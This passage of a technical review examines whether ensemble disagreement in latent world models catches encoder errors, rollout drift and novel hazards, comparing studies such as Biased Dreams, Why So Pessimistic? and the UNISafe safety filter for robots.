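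The two results are compatible if what matters is where the members branch. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes a continuum from early to late branching, in which later branching saves parameters but reduces diversity. Ensemble heads on a finished latent are at the late end. The survey ranks uncertainty estimates as strongest when the members are complete networks that converge to different solutions.

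Even an ensemble of complete networks may add less than the disagreement among them suggests. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test of detecting house numbers, a single network scored 0.893 and the full ensemble scored 0.924, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Abe and colleagues studied ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The networks within each ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the difference almost vanished between images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement was also high on much the same images where a single larger network improved on a small one.

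Most of Abe and colleagues' shifted images still showed familiar classes, photographed or processed differently, so their result may not carry over to an object absent from every network's training data. The result also relies on class probabilities, which express a classifier's uncertainty and have no equivalent in many dynamics heads. The heads in Plan2Explore predict with a fixed noise level, and Offline DV2 leaves predicted noise out of its penalty, so disagreement is the only warning available in those agents.

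The algebra applies to world models as well as classifiers, since it covers any predictor that reads shared features. The size of the effect may differ, because the reconstruction loss probably makes a world model's encoder keep more of the image than a classifier does. The classifier experiments also compare house numbers with photographs of animals, which differ in almost every pixel, whereas a spill changes only a small patch of a familiar corridor and should be harder for any ensemble to detect.

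Optimisation adds a difficulty that classifier tests do not capture. Detection scores average over a fixed set of images, but training pushes a policy towards whatever the model overrates. A shared error on one situation in a thousand would hardly change a detection score, yet the policy could learn to bring that situation about.

### Separate networks in offline reinforcement learning

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) made the comparison in offline reinforcement learning, using ensembles of value networks as the critic. Its method trains the policy to maximise the ensemble's average estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation, so disagreement acts as a penalty, much as in *MOPO*.

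The hardest tests used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a reward only near the goal and data recorded as the robot wandered along arbitrary paths. With 64 separate networks, the method scored about 73 and 71 on the two datasets from the largest maze, where the best earlier results were about 40 and 48. With four separate networks, it scored 47 and 58. Three more computationally efficient designs, including heads on a shared trunk and BatchEnsemble, failed in most maze settings but were competitive on easier running and walking tasks.

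This is closer to the world-model problem than classification is, because a policy was optimising against the ensemble. But the networks predicted values rather than next states, and their inputs were body states rather than images. A shared trunk might do more or less harm when it also has to compress images.

Training slowed more with separate networks than with separate heads. With four members, it ran at 0.64 times the speed of a single network when the members were separate networks and 0.92 times when they were heads. With 64 members, the figures were 0.11 and 0.88. Researchers have looked for designs between these two. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on networks in which each member has its own input and output layers, and so its own path through a shared body, but notes that such networks have reportedly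 struggled to fit more than two members.

Ensemble members can also become correlated by learning from the same targets. Many methods train all value networks towards one shared pessimistic estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that this can turn the intended penalty into a bonus for some actions, which happened in 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems. In the mazes, separate networks with shared targets failed completely. The heads in LOMPO also share targets, which are the latents produced by their single encoder, but the proof does not cover that case.

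### Comparing models with different latents

A world-model ensemble with separate encoders would work roughly like this:

1. Train several complete world models on the same dataset, each with its own encoder, memory, transition model and output heads.
2. Give all of them the same recorded images, which each turns into its own latent.
3. Choose a sequence of actions and let every model imagine what follows.
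4. Compare the outcomes in a form that means the same thing in every model, and subtract a penalty for their spread.

The last step cannot compare the models' latents directly, which is one of the reasons LOMPO uses a single latent space. It can instead compare their predicted rewards, values or decoded images. The third step also needs a rule for which latents the policy receives, because a policy that takes latents as input can use only the kind it was trained on. One option is to give the policy one model's latents and run the other models on the actions it chooses.

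Rewards are the simplest choice because every model predicts them on the same scale. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) uses the variance of predicted rewards as one of its uncertainty measures, though its ensemble takes states rather than encoded images as input. But rewards can reveal a danger late or not at all. Suppose one model predicts that the delivery robot will slip on the spill and another predicts that it will drive on. Both predict a reward of 1 for the current step, so their predicted rewards do not differ until the next step. If slipping did not reduce the reward, they would never differ.

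Values reflect outcomes further ahead. In the same example, one model assigns driving on a value of 1 and the other a value of 10, a sample variance of 40.5. Measuring this disagreement requires a separate critic for each model, and Ghasemipour and colleagues' results suggest that the critics should not share a training target. Values also leave out anything that the reward leaves out.

Decoded images do not depend on the reward, but the mean squared difference between them weights every pixel equally. Suppose two models predict the same 64 by 64 image, except that one includes a 4 by 4 obstacle that changes 16 pixels from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference is 16/4,096, or about 0.004. Two images without the obstacle that differ in brightness by 1/16 at every pixel have the same mean squared difference. A penalty on pixel differences could therefore be as large for a harmless change in lighting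 as for a disagreement about whether an obstacle is present.

All of these options take several times as much computation as adding heads. Each extra model needs its own pass over the images during training and its own imagined rollouts, and a planner would have to run every encoder on every new image. By contrast, Sekar and colleagues report that their one-step heads add little computation because they train in parallel on latents that the world model has already produced. In Şuteu and Şerban's CIFAR-100 test, four separate image networks had 344 million parameters and the shared version had 86 million.

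*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) discusses the practical difficulty of ensembling a whole recurrent state-space model and instead attaches an ensemble of latent predictors to a single Dreamer model. It acknowledges that this ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) plans from camera images with ensembles of latent models, but uses them to seek out uncertain outcomes, as Plan2Explore does.

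*PlaNet of the Bayesians* (2020) uses a neural network ensemble to represent uncertainty in the latent models of PlaNet, the 2018 agent that introduced the recurrent state-space model. The resulting agent consistently reached better final performance than PlaNet on continuous control tasks, which shows that ensembling can help a latent planner. This result is weak evidence about encoder errors, because a higher score on familiar tasks does not show whether the ensemble members would disagree about an image that was encoded incorrectly.

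A compromise that takes less compute would be to train two or three encoders with several heads on each. The spread among heads on one encoder would estimate s², and the spread between encoders would estimate v². With only two encoders, the estimate of v² is rough because both may make similar errors.

### When separate encoders make the same mistake

Suppose each of five encoders cannot distinguish half of all spills from dry floor. If their errors are independent, all five miss a given spill only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But suppose instead that 40% of spills are invisible to every encoder, and that each encoder independently misses one in six of the rest. Each encoder still misses half of all spills, but all five miss the same spill just over 40% of the time. A single encoder's error rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one holds. In the second case, adding more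 encoders would not reduce the 40%.

Whether separate encoders help probably depends on why an encoder merges the two situations. If the camera never recorded the difference, as with the temperature of the wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding encoders cannot recover it. If the training loss gives small objects almost no weight, every encoder trained with that loss will tend to drop them. Separate training seems most promising for things absent from the training data, because the loss doesn't determine how an encoder treats them, and the result may depend on its random starting weights.

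Mootz and colleagues' hidden-block experiment fits this reasoning but does not test it. The safety encoder that detected the block was separate, but it was also trained on a different objective. A second world model trained from new random weights might also have missed the block.

Complete networks trained independently can still agree on wrong predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data such as road maps and molecules by passing information between connected points. On a task of estimating traffic speeds, an ensemble of five had almost uniformly low uncertainty, even far from the measured roads. On a score that combines accuracy with how well the uncertainty matches the actual errors, where lower is better, the ensemble scored 2.39, a single network 2.51,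 and a constant guess that ignored the road 1.37.

Across their other datasets, ensembling raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, compared with roughly 20% in well-known results from computer vision. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five. Vieira and colleagues attribute the networks' agreement to their architecture, which smooths predictions across neighbouring points whatever the starting weights. Image encoders lack this bias, and the vision results suggest that separately trained ones differ more from each other. But the study shows that a shared architecture can produce a large common error even when the networks share no weights.

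Abe and colleagues found the same pattern in ensembles that mix architectures as in ensembles that use only one. Large models may bring a further problem. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch (2025) in which an ensemble of large models behaved like one with far fewer members, because each model was already something like an ensemble internally.

Disagreement can also be a misleading signal of danger when no camera or image encoder is involved. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a simulated robot used lidar, which measures distances, to plan a path around fixed and moving obstacles. Without a penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision. Penalising ensemble disagreement raised this to 30%, and a heavier penalty raised it to 34%. With 200 episodes per setting, the rise could partly be chance, but the penalty did not help. Penalising predicted closeness to obstacles instead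 cut collisions to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%.

The model's uncertainty was often low near obstacles and high in open areas with little data. Across situations, disagreement correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to a collision, so the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, some of which were narrow passages. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the robot can observe everything relevant and the costs change smoothly. Even a robot that predicts collisions accurately needs a reward or safety rule that treats them as bad, which an ensemble does not provide.

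## Imagined rollouts that drift back to familiar latents

Even when the encoder distinguishes an unusual situation from familiar ones, the warning can disappear later in the rollout. Suppose the delivery robot has tipped against a kerb, which never happened in its dataset. The encoder gives the tilted image an unfamiliar latent, and the heads disagree about what follows. But the transition model was trained only on upright robots, so after a step or two it may predict the latent of an upright robot in a corridor. The heads agree there, so the rest of the rollout looks safe even though the real robot is still stuck. In one test of safety filters, a simulated car jumps to safety in a similar way.

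| | Encoder aliasing | Drift in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Latent of the real image | Familiar | Unusual |
| Disagreement at the first imagined step | Low | High |
| Disagreement at later steps | Low | Falls as the rollout reaches familiar latents |
| Source of the error | Encoder | Transition model |
| Effect of a new image | The latent stays wrong | The latent can recover |

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* offers a way to tell encoder errors from dynamics errors by when they first appear. An encoder error exists at horizon zero, before the model has predicted anything, while a dynamics error can appear only after at least one predicted step.

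### Local and global uncertainty

Disagreement among one-step heads measures local uncertainty, the uncertainty about what follows from one latent and one action. Global uncertainty is about how far the whole trajectory may have moved from what would really have happened.

The two can come apart if the learned model contracts, meaning that each step brings different latents closer together. Suppose one step under a fixed policy shrinks the distance between any two latents by at least a factor c, where c is below 1. Two rollouts that start at z₀ and z′₀ then satisfy:

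‖zₖ − z′ₖ‖ ≤ cᵏ · ‖z₀ − z′₀‖

Let z₀ be the tilted robot's latent and z′₀ a familiar latent 10 units away, with c = 0.7. After ten steps, the two rollouts are at most 0.28 apart. If disagreement under the policy changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the tilted rollout's disagreement can then exceed the familiar one's by at most 1.4, down from 50 at the start, even though the real robot may not have moved at all.

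The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite case, in which the dynamics stretch distances by a factor L > 1. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after H steps can grow roughly like ε·Lᴴ/(L − 1). For ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, that is about 0.3 after ten steps and 455 after fifty. Such a rollout soon leaves the region of the data, and the heads are more likely to disagree there. A contracting model can be just as wrong about the robot while still producing latents similar to those in the data.

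The penalty can still work when disagreement is low late in a rollout. Suppose the tipped robot earns no further reward, but the model predicts a reward of 0 for the current step and 1 for every later step. With γ = 0.9, the model values the tilted latent at 9 instead of 0. In the error sum from *MOPO*'s proof, the whole 9 comes from the first step, when the model wrongly predicts that the robot returns upright. After that, the heads correctly predict what an upright robot would do.

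A penalty of 9 on the first step would therefore cancel the entire error. If the penalties are 4, 1, and then almost zero, they add up to 4.9 after discounting, and the tilted latent still appears to be worth 4.1. The penalty has to be large enough while the rollout is returning to familiar latents, but it doesn't need to stay high afterwards.

MOReL's hard cut-off would end the rollout at the first large disagreement, so the policy could not collect the false rewards after it. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* uses a similar rule while fitting the world model, ending multi-step predictions when uncertainty is too high. The rule reduced computation and kept or improved accuracy over long horizons.

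### Disagreement and true error in Biased Dreams

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether local disagreement reflects global error in the recurrent state-space model. They trained Dreamer agents from camera images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running, hopping and walking. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps, each with a different random seed. They repeated the study with two versions of the model, one with continuous stochastic states and one with categorical states.

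For each world model, they also trained five external predictors that predict the next recurrent state from the latent and action. Training them does not change the world model. All five use latents from the same encoder and recurrent network, so they are ensemble heads in the sense used here.

To measure the true error, the researchers added a decoder that estimates the robot's body position from the latent. They could then run an imagined rollout's actions in the simulator and compare the predicted and simulated body positions at each step. Adding the decoder made almost no difference to the agents' scores.

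The procedure was as follows:

1. Generate 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states for each trained model.
2. From these rollouts, select the ten latents with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unusual starts.
3. Run ten new 50-step rollouts from each selected latent, with the trained policy choosing actions from the imagined latents.
4. For comparison, run rollouts that receive a new image at every step and predict only one step ahead.

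In pure imagination, the body-position error grew from both familiar and unusual starts. Disagreement, however, stayed low from familiar starts, and from unusual starts it began high but quickly fell to the familiar level. When the model received new images, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the initially large error from unusual starts shrank. The images could therefore correct the latent, as one would expect if the problem lay in the transition model.

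Berger and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement to attractor behaviour, the transition model's tendency to pull rollouts towards latents that the training data cover well. They projected the latents of each task's best training run onto two dimensions and drew the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unusual starting points joined the main path that familiar rollouts followed. This pattern appeared in all four tasks and both versions of the model.

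For contrast, the researchers examined an ensemble that predicts a running robot's physical state directly. Its unusual rollout became unstable, and both error and disagreement stayed high. This comparison is only illustrative because it uses a different version of the running task and a single rollout, the one with the highest average uncertainty. They describe the attractor evidence as qualitative and call it "observations rather than definitive findings".

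Across these tasks, the imagined rollouts also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues used all 1,000 random starts from each run for this comparison, so the result does not depend on the choice of unusual latents. If the familiar latents are mostly those of a robot moving well, a rollout that drifts towards them will also drift towards high rewards.

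At least two other causes are possible. One is model exploitation: the policy trained inside this model, so it may have learned to take advantage of the model's errors. The other is that the test replayed the imagined actions in the simulator without letting the policy react. A running robot that follows a fixed list of actions can fall after a small deviation, even one the policy would have corrected. Some of the error in both reward and body position may come from this lack of feedback.

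### What the unusual starts leave out

Berger and colleagues chose their unusual starts by high disagreement among the heads. This excludes the spill that the encoder maps to the same latent as dry floor, because the heads agree there from the first step. The experiment therefore tests how a warning disappears during a rollout, but not how often the encoder prevents one from appearing.

Disagreement is also likely to fall somewhat because the starting latents were selected for extreme values. If disagreement varies from step to step, the ten highest values among tens of thousands of latents will usually be followed by lower ones, even without an attractor. This could explain part of the rapid fall in disagreement, but not why the body-position error kept growing. Starting from physically unusual poses, regardless of their disagreement, would avoid both problems.

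The agents also learned online. They collected another episode after every 100 model updates, with random variation in their actions, so their data included the results of their own mistakes. An offline dataset of expert behaviour might contain no mistakes, which could strengthen the pull towards good behaviour, but these experiments do not measure that effect.

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) fitted a recurrent state-space model to 96,000 recorded frames of expert driving in a simulator and trained a readout to detect obstacles from the latent. They tested the readout on 100 scenes with an obstacle and 100 without, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

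| Latent | Obstacle readout |
|---|---|
| From the real image | 0.85 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| After 5 imagined steps | 0.77 |
| After 10 imagined steps | 0.74 |
| After 15 imagined steps | 0.71 |

The encoder had kept much of the information about the obstacle, but the imagined rollouts gradually lost it. Disagreement among five transition heads separated the two kinds of scene no better than chance, scoring 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen. The planner avoided obstacles only when the simulator gave it their coordinates.

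These results come from a single trained model. Its readout was trained only on latents of real images, so part of the decline may come from applying it to imagined ones. The planner also slightly rewarded disagreement instead of penalizing it. Disagreement need not be high for an obstacle that is familiar from training. A more direct test would check whether disagreement rises in the rollouts where the obstacle disappears.

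Imagined rollouts can similarly lose the effect of a slippery floor. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the friction under a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the policy's real reward dropped from about 650 to 200. They measured how far each step departed from motion at constant velocity. Over 64 steps, this measure changed with friction in the simulator but stayed flat in the imagined rollouts.

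However, the model received only five images before each rollout, less than one full stride, which may not have been enough to reveal the friction. The study also covers only one task and does not measure disagreement, so it supports the idea that rollouts return to familiar motion but not the claim that the heads' predictions agree when they do.

### Five predictors on one frozen encoder

*The Intervention Gap* tests disagreement in another type of world model. Vakalis compared five predictors trained from different starting weights. All five share one frozen encoder, DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that was not trained on the robot's data.

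Vakalis used Spearman's ρ to test whether predictions with more disagreement also had larger errors. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. For actions from a trained policy, ρ was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). For random actions, it was 0.027, and the interval included zero.

A follow-up varied the starting situations and the actions separately. Disagreement predicted error less well as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour. Offline training can also push a policy towards rare actions, but random actions are an extreme case, and a learned policy may stay closer to the recorded actions.

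This test measures error as the distance between the predicted features and the encoder's features of the real outcome. If the encoder doesn't represent a spill, the spill is missing from both and adds nothing to the measured error. Even ρ = 0.678 is therefore evidence only about the predictors' errors within the encoder's latent space, not about encoder aliasing, which the test doesn't measure.

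The predictions showed some signs of an attractor. For all five predictors and both sources of actions, the predicted outcomes of different actions were closer together than the real outcomes. The predictions also moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. But the results did not meet the full criterion for attractor behaviour that Vakalis set in advance, and Vakalis does not attribute them to an attractor.

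Feature collapse also doesn't explain the paper's main failure, which occurred in three models of a different type, called LeWorldModel. These models wrongly predicted how actions would change a running robot's speed. Their predicted feature changes pointed in nearly the same overall direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is exact alignment. But the part of the predicted change that determined speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

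How well disagreement tracks prediction error depends on the model. Across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, ρ between the two was 0.776 for three TD-MPC2 models, a type of world model built for planning, and 0.417 for three new LeWorldModel runs. Vakalis also tried averaging disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for the five DINOv2-based predictors, but lowered ρ to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Distance is a weak signal if rollouts drift back, because the later latents are then close to the training data.

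### Filtering rollouts by disagreement

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, found that disagreement can still improve an agent. They added five heads like Plan2Explore's to DreamerV3 and used the heads' disagreement as an exploration bonus and to decide which imagined rollouts to discard.

The filter compares each step with other rollouts at the same depth. Let μₜ and σₜ be the running mean and standard deviation of disagreement at imagined step t. The agent flags a step if:

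uₜ > μₜ + 2σₜ

It discards a rollout if at least 25% of its steps are flagged, and trains the actor and critic on the rest. The thresholds differ by step because average disagreement rose with depth on all four benchmarks. A single threshold for every step performed worse.

After 100,000 training steps in a driving simulator, the method reached an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best competing method. The distance driven was 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. On six control tasks, the method's average score was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for the best competitor. It also had the best score on four of five Atari games and outperformed its competitors in memory mazes of two sizes.

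The exploration bonus accounts for some of these gains, but the filter alone also beat DreamerV3 in the driving test. So disagreement among heads on one encoder can identify rollouts that are harmful to learn from. The effect on safety is less clear. The full method's crashes were more severe than DreamerV3's, with an average intensity of 3,064 against 2,449, although its cars also drove further.

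The filter may also miss the kind of rollout that Berger and colleagues describe. Suppose a 16-step rollout starts at an unusual latent, has disagreement above the threshold for three steps and then returns to familiar latents. Only 19% of its steps are flagged, so the agent keeps it, including all the false reward after it reaches familiar latents. Liu and colleagues tolerate short rises in disagreement to keep rollouts that explore the edge of what the model has learned. A penalty for unsafe actions would need to give short rises more weight.

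### What could reconcile the results

The apparent conflict is that disagreement rises with depth for Liu and colleagues but falls from unusual starts, or stays low from familiar ones, for Berger and colleagues. The choice of tasks is unlikely to be the whole reason, since both studies include the hopping and walking tasks. Several other differences could matter:

- Berger and colleagues chose starts with extreme disagreement, while Liu and colleagues report averages over training rollouts.
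- Liu and colleagues reward the policy for reaching latents where the heads disagree. That alone could make disagreement rise during a rollout.
- Their heads predict the next image's features, which worked better in their tests than predicting the next recurrent or stochastic state. The heads in *Biased Dreams* predict the recurrent state.
- The *Biased Dreams* rollouts last 50 steps, several times as long as Dreamer's usual imagined rollouts.

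The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured the agent's score, while Berger and colleagues measured whether disagreement follows the error along a trajectory. A filter can improve the score by removing just some of the bad rollouts, even if disagreement does not follow the error.

The policy may be part of the attractor. A good walking policy acts to recover from a stumble, so a return to a normal gait is sometimes the correct prediction. Random actions remove this influence. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 48 imagined rollouts of a DreamerV3 walker with random actions for 40 steps. The latents moved far outside the region of the agent's experience instead of returning to it.

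The heads did not reliably notice. Wen and colleagues divided disagreement under random actions by disagreement under the true actions, so a value of 1 means no response:

| World model | Walker | Cheetah | Pendulum | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| R2-Dreamer (recurrent) | 1.33 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| EMERALD (transformer) | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
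| OC-STORM (transformer) | 4.18 | 2.18 | 0.86 | 1.35 |

Each figure uses five heads. Crafter is a survival game, and the other three are control tasks. Disagreement barely changed in DreamerV3 but more than quadrupled for the OC-STORM walker. Disagreement can therefore be low even when a rollout has not returned to familiar latents, and the effect of unfamiliar actions on disagreement varies widely between models.

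Imagined rollouts do not always contract. *LeHami* (2026) measures contraction as the distance between imagined rollouts divided by the distance between real ones. In a simulated mass on a spring, shrinking motion caused about 80% of the position error in two ordinary predictors. In the other environments, most of the error came from predictions falling out of step with the real system. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found no collapse in another latent model when replaying recorded actions. After 75 environment steps, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

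A decisive experiment would measure disagreement and true error in the same rollouts, with starting points chosen by physical state. It would compare a reward-seeking policy, an exploring policy and random actions. It would also correlate disagreement with error separately at each rollout depth, since both tend to grow with depth.

Agents might also keep a record of earlier doubt. Wen and colleagues train the transition model to report a doubt uₖ for each step, based on how much evidence supports the prediction. They convert it to a trust value τₖ, which is 1 when doubt is at its minimum, and multiply these values along the rollout:

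Cₙ = τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τₙ

If two steps each have a trust of 0.61 and all others have a trust of 1, the product falls to 0.37 and stays there. In a test on the running robot, removing the 20% of imagined steps with the lowest accumulated trust cut the average error by 32%, compared with 19% when using each step's doubt alone. Much of this advantage may come from removing later steps, whose predictions are usually worse. In tests on three control tasks, removing the deepest steps worked about as well as using accumulated trust.

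The same multiplication could apply to a trust value based on ensemble disagreement. For the tipped robot, the early disagreement would then reduce trust in every later reward. For the spill that shares a latent with dry floor, trust would start near 1 and stay there, because the heads never disagree.

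## Novel hazards and disagreement-based safety filters

Safety filters provide the best evidence that ensemble heads on one encoder can catch dangers missing from the training data. A latent safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can use the heads' disagreement during deployment as well as in training. Filters that used disagreement this way prevented many failures that a similar filter without the heads let through. But most of those failures began with an unusual action in a familiar scene, whereas the spill is an unusual scene in which a familiar action becomes dangerous.

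### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for failures that people can see easily but can hardly define in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Later researchers call this filter LatentSafe. It has three learned parts:

- The failure classifier, ℓ(z), gives a latent a positive score if the situation looks safe and a negative score if it shows a failure. It learns from recorded images with safe or unsafe labels.
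- The safety value, V(z), is the worst score the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can.
- The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest safety value.

If z′ is the next latent that the world model predicts, the safety value satisfies:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

If the safest possible rollout has scores of 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7, its value is −0.2, the lowest of them. In a sum of rewards, the later 0.7 would have offset the −0.2. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, once an arm has yanked up the bottom of an open bag, the sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down.

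During deployment, the filter predicts the next latent for each proposed action. If the value of that latent is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Both the value function and the fallback policy are trained in imagined rollouts, so training them causes no further accidents. In the researchers' tests, the filter identified safe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect.

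All of this depends on the world model. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the model and the classifier. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give an example in which a simulated car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but no recorded drive enters the rectangle. When the world model simulates the car driving into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place at the next step. A filter trained on such rollouts learns that the rectangle is harmless. The tipped robot's predicted return to an upright position is a similar error. In both cases, the transition model replaces an outcome that is missing from its training data with a familiar one.

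### Counting disagreement as a failure

The same researchers' method, UNISafe, adds ensemble heads to this filter:

1. Train a Dreamer world model on the recorded data and freeze it.
2. Train K small networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. K is ten for the car and five for the robot arms. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the latent.
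3. Measure the networks' disagreement, D(z, a), with the Jensen–Rényi divergence.
4. Set a threshold ε, using recorded trajectories held back from training.
5. Count every imagined step with disagreement above ε as a failure, and train the safety value and fallback policy accordingly.

All K networks read latents from one frozen encoder, so they are ensemble heads. The divergence compares the entropy of their combined prediction with the average entropy of their separate predictions:

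D(z, a) = H₂(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H₂

H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx

The first term covers all the uncertainty and the second covers the noise that the heads predict, so the difference reflects their disagreement. This version of entropy has an exact formula for bell curves, which makes it fast to compute. For two heads that predict a single number with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, it gives:

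D = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))

When the means are 2 apart, D is 0.38 if σ is 1 but only 0.12 if σ is 2. Like LOMPO's penalty, the divergence therefore discounts differences that are small compared with the predicted noise. It cannot exceed log K, which is about 2.3 for ten heads.

If u is the disagreement on the step that led to z, and κ is a positive constant, the new failure score is:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

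With κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.4, the score is at most −0.4, however safe the predicted latent looks. The safety value then carries this score back to earlier steps. When the imagined car jumps out of the rectangle, a single step with disagreement above the threshold marks the whole route as unsafe. By contrast, a summed penalty can be too small to cancel the false rewards that follow such a jump, as with the tipped robot.

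In a deployed robot, the filter overrides the proposed action if D(z, a) exceeds ε or if the predicted safety value is too low. A desktop computer can compute the latent and its uncertainty in less than 0.1 seconds.

Seo and colleagues kept the ensemble separate from the world model because the next latent keeps changing while the encoder is still learning, which can make training unstable. LOMPO addresses this by training one randomly chosen transition model at each step, but in their tests this produced weaker latents and less reliable uncertainty. With a separate ensemble, however, the heads can agree about a transition that the world model predicts badly.

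### Results on a car, a block stack and a tower

The first test is the cleanest, because the data contained no failures at all. A simulated car had to stay within 0.6 metres of the centre line, and all 1,000 recorded drives did so. Seo and colleagues knew the car's true dynamics, so they could calculate which states were really safe. They trained the same filter with six measures of uncertainty:

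| Measure of uncertainty | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught | Balanced accuracy | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Heads, spread of their means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Several transition models, as in LOMPO | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance, as in *MOPO* | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79.0% |
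| Density of latent and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 76.9% |
| Density of latent alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 64.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. The density measures estimate how common a latent, or a latent-action pair, is in the training data. Density of the latent alone missed 44% of unsafe states, and including the action reduced this to 13%. Seo and colleagues explain that the world model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking latents, so unfamiliarity is easier to detect from the step that led to a predicted latent than from the latent itself.

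In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data combined 1,000 careful drives with 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. From 181 difficult starts facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs and LatentSafe in 63%. Across all safe starts, the two were about equal (97% and 98%). With only ten random drives in the data, balanced accuracy was 0.93 for UNISafe and 0.79 for LatentSafe, but with 500 both reached 0.97. Disagreement therefore helps most where recorded failures are scarce. In this test, however, the researchers used the car's true position, which a robot relying on its camera would not have, to switch off the uncertainty rule outside the map, where the car was safe but the model had no data.

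The third test used camera images of a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The data included successes and failures, and each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
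| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, spread of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

With UNISafe, the arm failed half as often as it did unfiltered, but the filter overrode more than a third of its actions and left more trials incomplete. Replacing the divergence between the heads with the spread of their means reduced failures slightly further, mostly because the arm often did not finish. The divergence's main advantage here was that it interfered less. When a different policy controlled the arm, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 15% but increased incomplete trials from 4% to 28%.

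Seo and colleagues also used the divergence as a LOMPO-style penalty, subtracting half of D from the reward while a policy trained on the same recorded data. The policy dropped a block in 63% of trials. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%, but left a third of trials incomplete. In a harder version of the task, the filter cut failures from 95% to 36%. The same disagreement can prevent more failures in a filter than in a penalty. However, the comparison doesn't isolate how D was used, because the filter also learned from failure labels, and the researchers report only one penalty strength.

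Finally, a real robot arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The 720 training trajectories contained 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had collapsed the tower and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, and UNISafe intervened more than twice as often. These replays show how well the filter stops bad actions, but not how often it would block good ones. Unlike the first car test, they also do not isolate unseen failures, because the training data included collapses.

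### Unusual actions and wrong latents

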